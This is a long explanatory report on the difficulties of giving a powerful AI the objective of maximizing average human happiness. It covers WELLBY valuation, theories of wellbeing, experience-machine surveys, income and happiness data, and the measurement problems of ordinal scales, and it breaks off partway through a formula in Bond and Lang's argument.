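# Why aggregating human happiness into a single AI objective is harder than it looks

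## The proposal: measure everyone's happiness and maximize the average

The average-happiness objective is a proposed goal for a powerful artificial intelligence (AI), which would measure each person's happiness and act to make the average as high as possible. It is one of a wider group of proposals for an AI that maximizes human happiness. *Happiness maximizer*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, briefly describes this group and records the claim that a lot would predictably go wrong with such an AI. Bill Hibbard proposed an early version in 2001, in which the AI would learn to recognize smiling faces and treat them as its reward. Researchers are also studying milder versions. Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, in its *Annual Report 26* (2026), lists among its questions how best to write algorithms that optimize wellbeing.

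Most parts of the proposal are older than AI. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether to judge actions by the happiness they produce. Economists have argued about whether anyone can add one person's happiness to another's, and survey researchers have for decades asked people to rate their own happiness on a scale.

This report distinguishes wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the person living it, from a happiness score, which is the number an AI receives as its measure of how happy someone is. The score could come from a survey answer, a reading of facial expressions, or another model's guess.

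### The formula and the optimizer

Take a population of n people and write h₁ for the first person's happiness score, h₂ for the second person's, and so on. The objective is to maximize

(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Suppose we measure four people's happiness on a scale from 1 to 10. Ana scores 8, Ben 7, Chloe 6 and Dev 3. The scores add up to 24, so the average is 6.

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions by how well they do on some objective. Given this one, it predicts the score each person would have after each action open to it, works out the average for each action, and takes the action with the highest. Suppose it can do nothing, do something that helps Ana a little, or do something that helps Dev rather more:

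| Action | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Help Ana | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6.25 |
| Help Dev | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |

The optimizer helps Dev. If the help might fail, it weights each outcome by its probability. An even chance of moving Dev to 5 or leaving him at 3 therefore has an expected average of 6.25, the same as helping Ana. The optimizer compares actions only by their predicted average, regardless of how they raise the scores.

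Maximizing the average is equivalent here to maximizing the total, because when the number of people is fixed, the action with the highest total also has the highest average. The two instructions can lead to different actions only when an action can add or remove people.

### The case for it

Every person's score enters the average with the same weight, 1/n. A one-point gain for a monarch raises the average as much as a one-point gain for a cleaner. This reflects a dictum attributed to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Many organizations pursue objectives that don't weight people equally. For example, a firm that maximizes revenue has most reason to please the customers with the most money.

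Happiness is also one of the least controversial targets to choose. People who disagree about religion, markets and art mostly agree that it is bad for someone to be miserable. Defenders of the proposal can accept that other things have value too, as long as happiness tracks enough of what matters to be a useful guide.

Averaging also gives the AI a way to settle conflicts between people's interests. Almost any large decision makes somebody worse off; a new railway line, for example, has to run past someone's home. An AI forbidden to cause any loss could do very little. The economist John Harsanyi gave a formal argument for settling such conflicts by averaging. If an action takes Ana from 8 to 7 and Dev from 3 to 6, the average rises from 6 to 6.5, so the AI takes it.

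The objective also covers people whom an AI's owner might prefer to ignore. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where its goals include the welfare of everyone it affects. They give the example of a social network's recommendation system that maximizes engagement, as its developer intended, but also increases political polarization, which harms society. An AI that maximized average happiness across the whole public would have to count that harm, provided it showed up in people's scores.

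Korinek and Balwit use social welfare functions as a benchmark for social alignment. These are rules that combine everyone's wellbeing into one ranking or number for society, and the average is about the simplest. But Korinek and Balwit regard this benchmark as unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes against each other and leaves the rest unranked.

The remaining attraction is technical. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) expects that moral theories with a similar structure, in which an agent maximizes some quantity over time under uncertainty, will be easier to build into such systems than other theories. An average of happiness scores fits this structure as it is, while rights fit it badly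 because they rule out certain treatment of a person however much others would gain. Gabriel cautions that engineers' methods may therefore influence which values they can encode. Technical convenience is a fair reason to consider the proposal first, but it isn't evidence that the proposal is correct.

### From Bentham to Layard

The idea predates Bentham. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* names Francis Hutcheson and Cesare Beccaria among his forerunners, and describes it as plausible that he took the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" from Beccaria's 1764 treatise on crime and punishment. Bentham made the phrase his "fundamental axiom" in 1776 and then tried to make it a working method for writing laws.

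Bentham had already described the sum needed to calculate the average in his best-known book, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called the community a "fictitious body" whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it", and a later chapter discusses how to measure the value of a pleasure or a pain. His opening test for a law doesn't require maximizing happiness, however. A law conforms to the principle of utility if it adds more happiness than it takes away, so several rival laws could all pass. Elsewhere he did ask for the maximum. The historian J. H. Burns quotes a passage in which Bentham defines ethics as the art of directing people's actions towards "the greatest possible quantity of happiness".

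The British economist Richard Layard revived Bentham's aim in the 2005 book *Happiness*. Bentham had no data, but Layard argued that researchers could now measure happiness well enough for governments to pursue it. He also helped bring the measurement into government. Since 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked people, among other things, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The answer measures life satisfaction, a person's own overall judgment of their life. The London School of Economics' account of this work, *Understanding and improving subjective wellbeing*, reports that the official wellbeing questions now appear in more than 30 surveys and evaluations that inform policy. Layard is vice chair of a parliamentary group that recommended in 2014 that officials routinely assess how new policies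 affect wellbeing.

### The WELLBY

The WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is the closest measure in official use to the average-happiness objective. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Raising one person's life satisfaction by two points for three years yields six WELLBYs, as does raising six people's by one point for a year.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets a standard value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The low and high figures come from separate calculations.

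The low figure starts from the government's existing value for a year of life in full health, £70,158. People with no health problems report life satisfaction of about 8. The Treasury assumed that a life satisfaction of 1 is as bad as death, which makes a healthy year worth seven points, and £70,158 divided by 7 is £10,023. The 1 was a judgment call. Frijters and Krekel (2022), whose earlier work the Treasury had adapted, estimated that people are indifferent between living on and not living when their life satisfaction is around 2. Using 2 would raise the low figure to about £11,700.

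The high figure is based on income. Life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each extra pound raises it less the richer a person is. The Treasury chose an estimate of 1.96 points for each unit of log income. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, a point is then worth £30,673 divided by 1.96, or £15,649. The Treasury rounded both figures and took the midpoint.

If a randomized trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the analyst multiplies 0.2 by the £13,000 price and enters a benefit of £2,600 per participant for each year. In the guidance's example, being unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, which the same calculation values at £5,980 a year on top of lost wages. Where wellbeing captures all of a policy's effects, analysts can leave out the price and compare options by their cost per WELLBY.

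The method draws on people's actual experiences, which older methods often do not. A study for the water company Anglian Water matched survey answers to records of actual floods. At the WELLBY price, sewage flooding inside a home came to £145,220 per property, compared with £101,500 from surveys that asked people to value a reduction in flood risk. The Treasury suggests that part of the gap may arise because one method used real floods and the other hypothetical ones, though the study acknowledges that factors missing from its data may have affected the estimates.

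A point of life satisfaction counts the same whoever gains it, and a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. WELLBY arithmetic is therefore very close to the average-happiness objective without dividing by the number of people. Frijters and Krekel's scheme is even closer, because in it the government maximizes an expected value, using predicted changes in life satisfaction compared with the status quo. This is the procedure the AI would follow, except that civil servants carry it out.

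The UK government stops well short of that. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its main guide to assessing public spending, treats wellbeing valuation as one of several techniques for things that have no reliable market price. Officials must also weigh risks, effects that nobody can price, and how gains and losses fall on different groups. They reject any option that misses the proposal's objectives, however well it scores, and they don't make the final decision. The technique is not in constant use either. According to Hansard (2026), the record of the UK Parliament, an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the wellbeing guidance, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 text and to the new Green Book's support for considering wellbeing. Four months later, *Wellbeing and the Budget*, by the World Wellbeing Movement, a charity that campaigns for the method,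 complained that departments used the guidance "in a limited and inconsistent way". The WELLBY is good evidence that a serious institution can define happiness points, price them and add them up, but it provides no experience of a system that acts on the total alone.

### Ordinal and cardinal measures

Adding and averaging happiness points makes sense only if every point represents the same amount of happiness. An ordinal measure gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. A cardinal measure also shows the size of the differences, like a thermometer, on which the step from 10 to 15 degrees equals the step from 20 to 25.

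The difference can change what an AI does. If happiness scores are only ordinal, any relabelling that keeps them in the same order is equally accurate, and squaring every score is one such relabelling. On the original numbers, helping Dev gives a higher average than helping Ana, 6.5 to 6.25. After squaring, helping Dev gives 64 + 49 + 36 + 25 = 174, an average of 43.5, and helping Ana gives 81 + 49 + 36 + 9 = 175, an average of 43.75. The AI would now help Ana instead of Dev because squaring changed the spacing between the scores, even though nobody's happiness has changed.

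HM Treasury openly relies on the stronger kind of measure. Its guidance notes that wellbeing studies typically assume that going from 3 to 4 adds as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody. The first assumption makes one person's scale cardinal. The second goes further because it compares different people, although the guidance calls it "cardinality".

### Six choices inside the formula

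Anyone who wants to run the formula on real people has to make six choices first.

1. Which happiness? Dev's 3 could describe his mood this afternoon, his verdict on his life as a whole, or how far he is getting what he wants.
2. What number? Some instrument has to turn Dev's state into a 3 and not a 4, on a scale whose steps are even enough to average.
3. What exchange rate between people? Adding the scores treats one of Ana's points as equal to one of Dev's.
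4. What combining rule? The average ignores who has the points. Other rules give extra weight to whoever is worst off, or set a floor that nobody may fall below.
5. Which people? Someone has to fix n, and with it the standing of future children, animals and perhaps digital minds.
6. What happens under optimization? Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev had their scores before any machine was trying to raise them, and a powerful optimizer may find ways of raising a score that its designers never considered.

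## Which happiness: pleasure, life satisfaction, fulfilled desires or a good life

Suppose Dev's 3 is the average of how he felt at a dozen moments this week. He looks after his father, who has dementia, and most of his days are tiring and dull. But when a survey asks him to judge his life as a whole, he answers 7 because he thinks he is doing something worthwhile, and he wants to carry on. An AI working from the 3 has much more reason to move his father into a care home than an AI working from the 7. An AI that tries to give Dev what he wants would send help to the house instead.

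Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Derek Parfit set out the division in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it standard while arguing against it. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain determine a person's wellbeing. Desire theories hold that people are better off when they get what they want. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons that go beyond enjoying or wanting them. Life satisfaction is a fourth candidate. Few philosophers defend it as a theory of wellbeing, but the WELLBY measures it.

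### Hedonism

It is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it, such as a pension they never draw or think about. Hedonists conclude that the benefit is the enjoyment itself. Their theory gives an AI one kind of thing to measure, experienced happiness, which is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. Bentham valued an experience mainly by its intensity and duration, so on his view an hour of pleasure at strength 4 is worth two hours at strength 2.

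The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the trouble with adding up pleasure through a choice between two lives. You can have eighty fulfilling years as a human, or live as a barely sentient oyster that feels a very faint pleasure for as long as you like. Suppose the human life contains 7 units of pleasure a year, or 560 in all, and the oyster's life contains a hundredth of a unit a year. The oyster's total reaches 560 after 56,000 years, so any longer oyster life counts as better, but many people would still choose the human life.

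John Stuart Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, so no quantity of basic animal pleasure outweighs the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. His test was which pleasure people prefer when they have experienced both. Critics object that this abandons hedonism, because if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, then something besides pleasantness matters. A hedonist could also accept the result. Nobody can easily imagine what 56,000 years would be like, which may partly explain our reluctance to become an oyster.

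### The experience machine

Robert Nozick posed a harder case in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You would believe it was all real while you were inside. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay out. If feelings are all that matter to wellbeing, plugging in is the best thing almost anyone could do for themselves.

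Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and many philosophers took that refusal as proof that hedonism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives a more careful version of the argument, in which most people care about living in reality and the best explanation is that living in reality is good for them. Hedonists therefore need a better explanation, and since 2010 philosophers have used surveys to look for one.

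In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers asked 79 first-year students to choose between Nozick's experience machine and reality, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. About a third of these gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophical training doesn't seem to reduce such mistakes much. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made them, compared with 39% of laypeople.

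In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested a different explanation, status quo bias, which is an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. To remove its pull towards reality, he told students that they were already in the machine. Of the 24 told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 wanted to leave. Half wanted to leave when told that their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and just over half when told nothing about it. The groups were very small, and the prison gave students a reason to stay besides status quo bias. The design also reverses the bias instead of removing it, because the machine is now the status quo.

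Weijers tried to get rid of the bias altogether. His students had to advise a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who had enjoyed the machine half far more. Here 55% chose the machine for him, up from 16% in Nozick's version. Weijers also ran scenarios in between, which show where the rise of about 40 points came from:

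| Scenario | Share choosing the machine | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% | |
| Your own choice, with fewer distracting details | about 32% | 16 points |
| The same choice on behalf of a stranger | about 44% | 12 points |
| A stranger who has already lived half his life in a machine | about 55% | 12 points |

The last step is the cleanest test of status quo bias, and an earlier run of the survey also found a gap of about 12 points at that step. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, since your own life wouldn't change, so its full effect could be as large as 24 points. Either way, the bias explains only a minor part of the 84% who turned down Nozick's original offer.

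Some of what looks like attachment to the status quo may be attachment to people. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving the machine in De Brigard's cases also meant losing everyone you knew there. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) followed this up in online surveys of American adults. Of 140 people asked about an offer made to them alone, 42% thought they should accept. That rose to 68% among 101 people told that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, even though anyone who accepted would meet only simulations of those family and friends. The second version is closer to what an AI might offer, because an AI maximizing everybody's happiness would have no reason to leave your family out.

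A machine that simulates a life is much more popular than one that supplies only pleasure. In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked people about a future in which everyone was on a machine that gave pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only about 5% thought this future would be good.

In most of these surveys the machine also offers more pleasure than reality, so someone who values both might still choose it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the Boris case so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because people had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies, fairly convincingly, that he had asked people to explain their answers and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection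 is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing the real life, so even someone who is nearly sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too.

Hedonists have another explanation for the refusals. People get more pleasure from reading, games and friendship when they lose themselves in them than when they aim at pleasure, so believing that these things are valuable in themselves brings more pleasure. On this view, the intuition against the machine is a useful habit that hedonists can recommend. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk, and that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life already find meaning there.

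The results best fit the view that most people give reality some weight but will trade it for enough pleasure or company. Stevenson (2018) similarly treats the answers as calculations about trade-offs rather than direct intuitions about what is good for people. An AI that maximizes experienced happiness would give reality no weight, so if it had such a machine, it would put Dev in for a gain of a tenth of a point.

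### Life satisfaction

A life satisfaction score lets people decide for themselves how much each part of their life counts. Dev can count his father's comfort for more than his own lost sleep, and a neighbour can do the opposite. Nobody has to agree on what makes a life good before the survey goes out. Measuring life satisfaction also takes only one question.

But people can be satisfied with their lives because they are mistaken about them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. He would give his life the same score as a man whose family and colleagues were sincere. L. W. Sumner, who based a theory of wellbeing on life satisfaction, answered that satisfaction counts only if it is informed and reflects the person's own values. This answer deals with Kagan's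 case, but it makes the theory hard to apply to survey data, because no national survey checks whether respondents' beliefs about their marriages, for example, are true.

An objective based on life satisfaction would also have gaps. Babies have feelings but no opinion about their lives as a whole, and most adults seldom form one until someone asks them.

Life satisfaction may not be a separate account from fulfilled desires, since judging that your life is going well by your own standards is very close to judging that you have the life you want. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) suggest in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* that a question about happiness may suit a hedonist, and one about life satisfaction may suit someone who cares about preferences, but they warn against expecting too close a fit. Marriage researchers, psychologists and gerontologists devised most of these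 questions between the 1920s and the 1970s, for purposes unrelated to measuring what economists mean by wellbeing.

### Fulfilled desires

Economists turned to preferences partly because pleasure is hard to measure, while anyone can observe what people choose. Preference satisfaction, the extent to which a person gets what they want, also avoids the experience machine objection. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what they want from a machine that only gives them the experience of writing one.

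The simple version of desire theory fails because satisfying a person's current desire can make them worse off. An angry teenager whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub might hold a gun to his head and want to pull the trigger, but he would plainly be better off putting it down. Desire theorists reply that satisfaction over a whole life is what counts. Parfit challenged this by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free supply always satisfies. An addict would fulfil thousands of desires this way, yet there seems to be no reason to start taking the drug.

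The desire theory can give priority to people's wishes about the overall shape of their lives, which usually don't include addiction. But this doesn't resolve the case of an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to stay because he has no idea what being a cook or a gardener would be like. The next version therefore counts only what people would want if they knew all the facts. John Rawls's example is a brilliant mathematician who knows her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some people accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, while others conclude that a desire has to be for something worthwhile.

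A more basic objection is that desire theories seem to explain value backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be good to have written one, and wanting it doesn't make it good. A defender can answer that rejecting desire theories means telling an informed adult that she is wrong about her own good, and ask who is entitled to do that.

Each repair also takes the theory further from anything an AI could observe. Benjamin and colleagues use the term "idealized choices" for what people would choose with full information, time to think and no temptation. Nobody observes these choices, so economists use the closest evidence available, such as important decisions that people make repeatedly and get clear feedback on. An AI would have to guess the rest, and it might also influence the wants it was trying to satisfy.

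### Objective goods

An objective list might contain knowledge, friendship, achievement and health. Its main advantage is that it gives the expected answer in cases where the other theories don't. The deceived businessman lacks real friendship, the grass-counter wastes her talent, and the person in the tank achieves nothing. Some versions also explain what the items have in common. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, say that each develops human nature.

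Critics call objective lists of goods elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. One response is a hybrid theory, in which friendship or knowledge benefits people only when they enjoy or want it. Another is to add autonomy to the list, so that living in your own way is itself one of the goods.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the defence that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can believe that opera is better for you than television and still hold that nobody may interfere with what you watch. This works well for people, who can keep non-interference as a separate moral rule. It works badly for an AI whose objective is average happiness, because that objective includes no separate rules. If the happiness score comes from a list with opera on it, the AI has a reason to take away the television.

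### What income buys

The measures also give different results in practice, and economists and psychologists have studied this most closely for money. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) used more than 450,000 responses to Gallup's daily telephone survey of Americans. People rated their lives on a ladder scale and answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt sad. Life evaluation rose steadily with the logarithm of income, but daily emotions improved only up to about $75,000 a year.

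An AI that took this at face value would stop raising incomes at $75,000 if its objective were people's feelings, but continue if its objective were life evaluation. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, later found no plateau. He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who received phone prompts at random moments and answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Experienced happiness rose with log income at nearly the same rate below $80,000 as above it. Life satisfaction also rose with income.

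The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) that each had been partly right. The plateau exists, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope against log income was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed, and among the happiest people it became steeper. The researchers suggest that money relieves some kinds of misery but cannot fix the misery that remains at higher incomes, such as that from bereavement or clinical depression.

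Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they asked yes-or-no questions. Most people with high incomes already gave the happiest possible answers, so researchers could use the survey to identify unhappy people but not to distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth had missed it because he looked only at averages, where the changes at the two ends of the distribution cancelled out.

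The contrast between feelings and life evaluation is therefore weaker than it looked in 2010, but it hasn't disappeared. In the phone data, log income correlates at 0.17 with life satisfaction and at only 0.09 with experienced happiness. Median experienced happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the Gallup data, the difference in feelings associated with having a headache was more than three times the difference associated with a fourfold gap in income. Kahneman and Deaton also found that income and education were more closely related to life evaluation, while health, loneliness and caring for a relative were relatively better predictors of daily emotions. An AI that maximized experienced happiness would probably spend more on pain relief and company, and less on incomes and schooling, than one that maximized life satisfaction.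 These findings compare different people, however, so they don't show how much any one person would gain from a pay rise.

### Choosing the less happy option

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, it would matter less whether an AI tracked happiness or preferences. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested whether people do in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). They gave about 2,700 people hypothetical dilemmas and asked which option they expected to make them happier and which one they would pick. One dilemma was between a job paying $80,000 that allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allows six.

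What people said they would choose matched what they expected to make them happier roughly five times in six. The mismatches leaned in particular directions, so they weren't just careless answers. For example, people were more likely to choose the better-paid job than to expect it to make them happier. Their predictions about purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness helped to explain their choices, even after the researchers had allowed for how happy people expected to be themselves.

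The choices in the study were hypothetical. The researchers had also picked dilemmas in which happiness and other goals might conflict, so one in six is not an estimate for everyday life. The same four economists later surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, a real decision that affected their careers. The trade-offs in these rankings again differed substantially from those in the students' happiness predictions. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to the actual choices than predicted happiness.

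A hedonist can say that the student who picks the prestigious hospital is making a mistake, while a desire theorist can say that she wants prestige more than she wants to feel good and is entitled to choose it. The surveys can't settle this disagreement, but they show that an AI maximizing predicted happiness would sometimes overrule people who knew what they were giving up.

### The colonoscopy trial

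Even a hedonist has to decide whether to trust feelings at the time or memories of them. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman showed how far the two can diverge in *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), a randomized trial with 682 patients. A colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, can be painful. For half the patients, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end. This made the procedure longer, but the extra time was less painful than what came before.

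Patients in the longer group rated their pain in the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary group. They also remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 compared with 4.9). This is an example of the peak-end effect, in which people's memory of an experience depends heavily on its most intense moment and its last one, and very little on how long it lasted.

To see how this misleads an AI, suppose a patient's pain over four minutes is 4, 7, 8 and 5, and the doctor can add two more minutes at 2.

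| | Ordinary procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain by minute | 4, 7, 8, 5 | 4, 7, 8, 5, 2, 2 |
| Total pain | 24 | 28 |
| Average of the peak and the end | 6.5 | 5 |
| Average pain per minute | 6 | about 4.7 |

An AI that minimizes remembered pain, or average pain during the procedure, would add the two extra minutes even though they only cause more pain. To avoid this mistake, the AI has to minimize total pain, or average pain over the whole day, so that it compares the extra minutes with what the patient would otherwise have felt.

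Memory still matters. The difference in the trial was only half a point, but patients in the longer group were slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy, which can prevent cancer. Patients may also live with the memory for years. A hedonist would count these as effects on later experiences, but would not substitute the remembered pain for the pain patients felt during the procedure.

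Most happiness data depend on memory to some extent. The Gallup questions were about the previous day, while people judging their life satisfaction look back over a much longer period. Phone surveys like Killingsworth's largely avoid relying on memory, but they are demanding, and Killingsworth knew of none that had used a representative sample. A less demanding compromise is the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people record in the evening what they did that day and how they felt.

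### What an AI would do with each target

| Target | What the AI does for Dev | What it favours elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced happiness | Moves his father to a care home | Treating pain, depression and loneliness, and experience machines if it can build them |
| Remembered happiness | Ends each hard week with something pleasant | Softening the worst moments and the last ones, however long the rest takes |
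| Life satisfaction | Leaves the arrangement alone | Income and education, and comforting illusions where they raise the score |
| Preference satisfaction | Sends a carer to the house | Whatever people want, including the addict's drug unless only informed wants count |
| Objective goods | Finds him a course and a choir | Knowledge, friendship and achievement, even for people who would prefer to be left alone |

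Pleasure, life satisfaction, fulfilled desires and a good life often go together. Severe pain, for example, feels bad, lowers life satisfaction, frustrates people's desires and gets in the way of friendship and work. The targets conflict where the AI can raise one score at the expense of another, and a powerful optimizer would have many more opportunities to do so than a government has.

### Averaging over the accounts

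Designers who can't decide between these accounts might have the AI weigh all of them. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend treating uncertainty about ethics much like uncertainty about facts. The AI would score each action on every account, weight the scores by how likely each account is to be correct, and take the action with the highest expected value.

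Suppose the designers think hedonism and preference satisfaction are equally likely. The care home gives Dev 7 for experienced happiness and 4 for preference satisfaction, an average of 5.5. Home help gives him 4 and 8, an average of 6, so the AI chooses home help. If the experienced happiness scale ran from −10 to 10 instead of 0 to 10, the same feelings would score 4 with the care home and −2 with home help. The averages would then be 4 for the care home and 3 for home help, and the AI would move his father into the care home.

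Both scales are cardinal and describe the same feelings, so neither is wrong. Hedonism provides a way to compare pleasures with each other, but not to convert points of pleasure into points of fulfilled desire, because it gives fulfilled desires no value of their own. MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each account's scores so that they vary by the same amount across the options. With two options and equal odds, this produces a tie. If the AI then considers a third option that scores 0 for experienced happiness and 6 for preference satisfaction, home help wins, even though the AI would never choose the third option.

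Other methods avoid a common unit. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent each account of happiness, and they bargain and vote. Each account gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true. Somebody still has to assign the seats and choose the voting rule, just as somebody has to choose the weights in an index that combines several dimensions of wellbeing.

The AI could also act only when every account favours the action, as with treating severe pain. It would then do a lot of good without anyone settling what wellbeing is. But it could not decide what to do for Dev, whose feelings and wishes conflict, and it would no longer be maximizing anything.

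## Turning a person's state into a number

Even after designers choose which kind of happiness they want, they can't give an AI direct access to it. The AI receives a number from some instrument, which for most existing data is a single survey question. Besides the UK's 0 to 10 question on life satisfaction, the best known is the Cantril ladder, which Hadley Cantril first used in the United States in 1959 and the polling company Gallup now uses worldwide. People imagine a ladder whose top step is "the best possible life for you" and whose bottom step is the worst, and say which step they are on. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, offer only three answers: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy.

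Killingsworth's phone prompts use another method, experience sampling. Older surveys seldom asked about feelings. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year, has measured life satisfaction since 1984 but added questions about feelings only in 2007, according to the psychology blog Replication Index.

A machine could also monitor faces, voices, heart rates or sleep instead of asking questions. It could collect these signals all day, including from people who can't answer a survey, such as babies. But a heart can race from joy or fear, and shop assistants smile because their job requires it. To find out what a signal means, researchers usually compare it with what people say about their feelings, so problems with those answers also affect how researchers interpret the signals.

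People's answers about their life satisfaction track something real. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) found that in German data from the 1980s, becoming unemployed went with a fall of 0.84 points in life satisfaction, and leaving unemployment with a rise of 0.92. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicted whether they would later quit or seek a change. But the answers are also noisy. The life events in Prati and Senik's study explained only about 1% of the year-to-year changes in life satisfaction.

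### Order and distance

The economist Andrew Oswald used the term "reporting function" for the rule by which a person turns an inner state into an answer on a scale. You can picture it as a row of cut-off points. A survey respondent, Dev, answers 3 whenever his state lies between his cut-offs for 3 and 4. If he answers 4 next year and his cut-offs haven't moved, he is better off. How much better off depends on how far apart the cut-offs are, and nobody can look at his inner state to measure that. A survey is therefore more reliable for ranking his states than for measuring the distances between them.

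Suppose an AI can carry out one of two policies. Policy X raises Ana from 8 to 10, and policy Y raises Dev from 3 to 4. Ben and Chloe stay at 7 and 6. The average is 6.5 under X and 6.25 under Y, so the AI chooses X.

If we replace each score with its natural logarithm, Ana's gain becomes ln(10) − ln(8), or 0.22, and Dev's becomes ln(4) − ln(3), or 0.29. The AI now chooses Y, although everyone's states are still in the same order. Equal proportional increases count as equal gains on a logarithmic scale, so Dev's increase of a third counts for more than Ana's increase of a quarter.

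An AI that maximized the median instead of the average would avoid this problem, because relabelling never changes who is in the middle. But the median lies between Ben and Chloe under both policies, so the AI would ignore both Ana's gain and Dev's.

### Bond and Lang's argument

Two American economists have argued that this problem affects almost every comparison of average happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, conclude that surveys with a few ordered answers cannot show which of two groups is happier on average unless researchers add strong assumptions. Their 2016 draft includes an example with these answers:

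| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier, with more people at the top and fewer at the bottom. We can calculate averages if we assume that everyone uses the same cut-offs and that happiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group. If we set the cut-off between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" at 0, and the one between "pretty happy" and "very happy" at 1, only one bell curve fits each group's answers. Group A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.59. Group B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68.

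Group B has the higher mean, but its happiness is more spread out, so its least happy 13% are worse off than the least happy 13% of group A.

The bell curve was only one way of putting numbers on happiness, however, and any relabelling that keeps the order fits the answers equally well. Bond and Lang replace each level of happiness h with −e^(−ch), where c is a positive number. This stretches the differences between unhappy people and squeezes the differences between happy ones. If μ is a group's original mean and σ its standard deviation, its new mean is

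−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

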